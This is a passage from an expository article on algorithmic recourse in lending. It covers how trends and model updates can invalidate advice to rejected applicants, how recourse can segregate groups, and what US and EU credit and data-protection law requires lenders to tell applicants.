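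They prove that it is possible to compute exactly what an action will do for a particular person in the future only if nothing about that future is random. Advice based on average effects among similar people can stay correct, but only if the averages and the pattern of variation around them don't change over time. Adding a fixed safety margin does not solve the problem, because any such margin will be too small for some trend and delay.

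An invented case shows what this means for fairness. Suppose rising rents add $500 a year to the debt of the applicant who must pay off $3,000. If they can repay $1,500 a year, they will have followed the advice after two years but will still owe $1,000 too much. They need three years and $4,500. A second applicant with the same profile who can repay only $750 a year reduces their debt by $250 a year, so they need 12 years and $9,000.

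Both applicants had the same cost of recourse on the day they were refused. If people who can only repay slowly are concentrated in one group, that group will face twice the effort and four times the wait, and none of the criteria that measure distance on the day of refusal would show this difference.

De Toni and his co-authors argue that recomputing the advice when someone reapplies doesn't solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to follow. In the example, recomputing would eventually get both applicants approved because their remaining debt keeps shrinking, but each new piece of advice would understate how much they still had to do. Someone who could repay only $500 a year would never be approved.

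The researchers propose forecasting the range of positions a person might be in by the time they finish an action, and choosing an action that works across that range. In simulations, existing methods failed more often as the trend got stronger, even with safety margins, and the forecasting method was more reliable. But it needs a reasonable forecast of the trend, which a lender may not have.

The lender's rule can change too. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, showed a trade-off between keeping advice easy to follow and reducing the chance that a model update will invalidate it. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, developed advice that withstands changes to the model and proved a limit on the extra effort it requires of applicants. Kayastha et al. (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic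 Recourse*, use a prediction of the future model to try to reduce that effort.

All these methods make the applicant do more to allow for the lender's uncertainty. In the debt example, a safety margin of two points means paying off another $1,000. Even without drift, this takes eight months for the person who can repay $1,500 a year and 16 months for the person who can repay $750. The same margin is therefore a heavier burden on a group that finds it harder to gain each point.

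A lender could bear the risk itself by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice by a certain date. This would work best for advice that makes people better able to repay, and could be expensive for other advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that when people can game a classifier by following its advice, predictions can get worse and the advice can stop working once the lender retrains the model. If thousands of drivers bought minivans to get cheaper insurance, owning one would stop indicating low risk, and the insurer would have a reason to ignore it. If places are limited, the promise would also take some that newcomers might have won.

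In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) go further and argue that offering recourse can do harm across a whole system, so nobody should assume it is beneficial.

### Groups that move apart

Recourse can also affect how much groups have in common. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, imagine a lender whose advice leads men to raise their credit scores and women to get more education. Each route might be the easiest for the people who take it, and the average effort could be the same for men and women. But a recession that made credit scores harder to raise would mostly hurt men.

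They measured segregation in a simple loan example with two features. Their index uses the average distances from men who repay to three other groups. It adds the distances to women who repay and to women who default, and subtracts the distance to men who default. The index rose from 2.90 to 3.23 when everyone who would default moved to the nearest approved profile, and to 3.42 when they moved instead to the nearest approved profile that was also realistic.

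Only the vertical feature affects the decision in this example, so the shortest route to approval is straight up, and men and women stay as far apart horizontally as they were. The index rises because the former defaulters are now closer vertically to the people who repay, which makes the unchanged horizontal gap a larger part of the distance between them.

The experiments on lending, school admission and law enforcement data are more relevant, because they used other measures of segregation. Ordinary recourse methods often increased segregation there too. The researchers' alternative, balanced recourse, directs people towards profiles common among the approved members of both groups. It cut the index to 2.35 in the simple example, and on the real datasets it reduced segregation without significantly increasing effort. These datasets describe real people, but the researchers simulated their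 responses by assuming that everyone would follow the advice exactly.

Gao and Lakkaraju accept that segregation is not always unfair, because groups may choose to specialise. The earlier study *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* found that different models can push groups' qualifications in different directions. To judge whether its advice is harmful, a lender would have to find out whether people chose those routes freely or had no realistic alternative.

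Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, plan advice over several rounds at once. Their method, SCARF, does not change the classifier and divides a limited budget for helping people across the population and all the rounds. It aims for demographic parity in each round (short-term fairness) and for the groups' features to become more alike (long-term fairness). It measures the difference between groups by how far one group's profiles would have to move to match the other's.

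They prove that spreading help over several rounds is never worse than saving it all for the last one, provided that more help never does harm and each extra amount brings a smaller gain than the one before. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, they report that SCARF managed the trade-off between the two kinds of fairness better than the alternatives. The classifier's threshold is fixed and there is no limit on places, so these results may not apply to a school where admitting one person means rejecting another.

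The long-term measure also includes differences unrelated to recourse. The credit card company satisfies the short-term criterion because it approves half of each group. The two groups' incomes differ by about $8,000 on the simplest version of the long-term measure, the same as the gap in their average shortfalls. But half of that difference comes from people above the cut-off, because group 0's high earners make more than group 1's, so advice for rejected people could narrow only the other half.

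## What the law requires and what rejected applicants are told

Researchers who study recourse often assume that lenders tell rejected applicants what to change. Barrainkua and colleagues write that emerging legislation now requires this. They point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act without naming an article of either, and elsewhere in the paper they claim only that a right to recourse is "slowly emerging". Even the weaker claim overstates the law, because the main American and European laws give refused applicants a right to reasons but not to a route to approval, or to one that is no harder than another group's.

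### Reasons without amounts

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to explain refusals. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a lender must notify the applicant and either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, interprets this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must be the main ones and accurately describe the factors the lender scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against someone, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore omit both the direction and the amount of the change an applicant would need to make.

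The sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist with entries such as "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Another form has a box for income below the lender's minimum, but no space to state the minimum.

A notice may not mention the feature that would be easiest to change. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. For example, suppose the applicant from the first section, who has 18 points and needs 24, is compared with the following averages.

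| | Points for income | Points for debt | Points for past defaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | −16 | −6 | 18 |
| Average of those who just passed | 45 | −18 | −3 | 24 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | −10 | −3 | 25 |

The notice would list income and past defaults under the first method, and debt and past defaults under the second. Paying off $3,000 of the debt would be enough, but the first notice would leave the debt out. Both notices would list past defaults, which nobody can undo.

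The sample notice that comes closest to recourse is the counteroffer, in which the lender refuses the request but names terms on which it would lend. Lenders can choose whether to make one.

### Reason codes in credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Lenders often give these factors as standard reason codes. Bell and colleagues cite code 24, "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which does not specify how many cards are too many or how far the balances would have to fall. The key factors also explain the score, not the lender's decision, so someone could improve on all of them and still be refused. The CFPB therefore does not accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

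Inaccurate reasons for a refusal can lead applicants to make the wrong changes. A CFPB circular on AI credit models (2024) gives the example of a model that refuses someone because of their profession. Telling that person they have "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, and they might look for a raise when they needed a different job. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025), and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists an earlier circular on complex algorithms. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B, but they no longer have official guidance on how it applies to AI models.

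### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained what this information must include in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority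 or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and her co-authors had proposed with the GDPR in mind. But the court offered it as one acceptable form of explanation and did not limit it to changes that people can make, so a lender could tell the applicant with 18 points that they would have been approved with no past defaults. The court did not require a company to approve someone who makes the change.

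The right to contest a decision is more useful to people whose records are wrong, such as those listed as having defaulted when they did not. They can get a refusal reversed without changing anything about themselves. Americans can similarly dispute errors in their credit reports. These rights can lead to approval only when the record is wrong.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system, including those for assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and it applies even if a human makes the final decision. Article 86 does not require advice on how to get a different decision. Barrainkua and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the Act, which did not contain this right.

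Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it postponed the article that defines high-risk systems. On a plain reading the right already applies, though a lender could argue that it has no effect until the definition applies.

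| Law | Right to reasons | Right to a route to approval | Right to an equally costly route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Yes, the main reasons | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Key factors behind a credit score | Only by correcting errors | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, for automated decisions | Only by contesting the decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most high-risk systems | No | No |

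### Unequal recourse as discrimination

Rejected applicants might still be able to challenge unequal recourse under discrimination law. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to goods and services. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A "particular disadvantage" need not be a lower approval rate, so a much longer route to approval could plausibly count. The case would then depend on whether the company could justify its rule. The credit card company could point out that its cut-off makes no mistakes, but the insurer that rewards minivan owners would have a much weaker defence.

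The American equivalent is disparate impact, and a claim usually starts from a difference in outcomes. The credit card company approves half of each group, so there seem to be no grounds for a claim. But if everyone it rejects got the $10,000 raise from the earlier example and applied again, it would approve 38% of the reapplicants in group 0 and 68% of those in group 1. The first rate is 56% of the second, well below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a rule of thumb in employment cases. Counting reapplicants separately would turn a gap in recourse into a gap in approval rates, which courts already know how to assess. The claim would be new, however, and the company could still defend its cut-off as accurate.

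This argument recently became much harder to make about credit. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal without an intention to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, removed it. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a group. The agency argues that the Act's text lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. The earlier regulation had relied on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts they could look at effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act itself prohibits unintentional discrimination.

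The new rule has been in force since 21 July 2026. Fair housing groups and two companies sued over it in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

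Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants may have a claim that credit card applicants lack. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders challenged in September. They complain that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

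That complaint also applies to some remedies for unequal recourse. Separate cut-offs for each group would treat applicants with the same income differently because of their race or sex, which ECOA generally prohibits. Special purpose credit programmes were an exception, allowing lenders to design loans for groups who would otherwise struggle to get credit, but the new rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. A lender could still choose features that reduce how much everyone far from approval must change to be accepted, or use a method such as MISOB, which does not require data on applicants' group membership.

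Intentional differences in advice remain illegal. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, which includes the July changes, gives the example of a lender that provides more comprehensive information to men than to similar women. A lender would do this if it told rejected men how much debt to pay off but gave similar rejected women only a reason code. American credit rules therefore protect people more clearly from unequal advice than from unequal distance to approval.

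### Missing records of real recourse

Bell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no public data on people acting on recourse, and called this lack "highly problematic for the field". They added that even the standard example, a bank telling a refused applicant how to get a loan, did not seem to exist outside the research literature. They considered reason codes the closest real equivalent.

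Researchers have relied instead on the Adult census records, German credit records, the COMPAS data on American defendants, and simulations. The Adult data do not come from applications. The German data record whether borrowers were good risks, but not what refused applicants did next. Researchers can use these datasets to measure how far people are from a model's decision boundary, but not how hard people find it to cross that boundary, how many try, or whether the advice works.

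Later studies by Fang and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Jabbari came closer by using real records or real people's judgements, but none followed anyone from a refusal to a second application.

Lenders already hold some of the missing records. Regulation B generally requires them to keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so a lender could match refusals with later applications from the same people. Mortgages would be the best place to start, because lenders must record mortgage applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, which they generally cannot ask about for other loans. The public mortgage data do not link one person's applications, so outside researchers would need a lender's cooperation. Even then, 25 months is too short for many routes to approval, since a lender might have discarded the first application of someone who needed three years to pay off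 a debt.

These records would show what people do after receiving today's vague notices. A lender could run a randomised trial to find out whether better information helps. All rejected applicants would get the usual reasons, and half would also learn how much they needed to change. Lenders are free to add this information to the sample forms. Comparing how many people in each half reapplied, how long they took and how many succeeded would give researchers their first direct measure of whether clearer advice narrows or widens the gap between groups.
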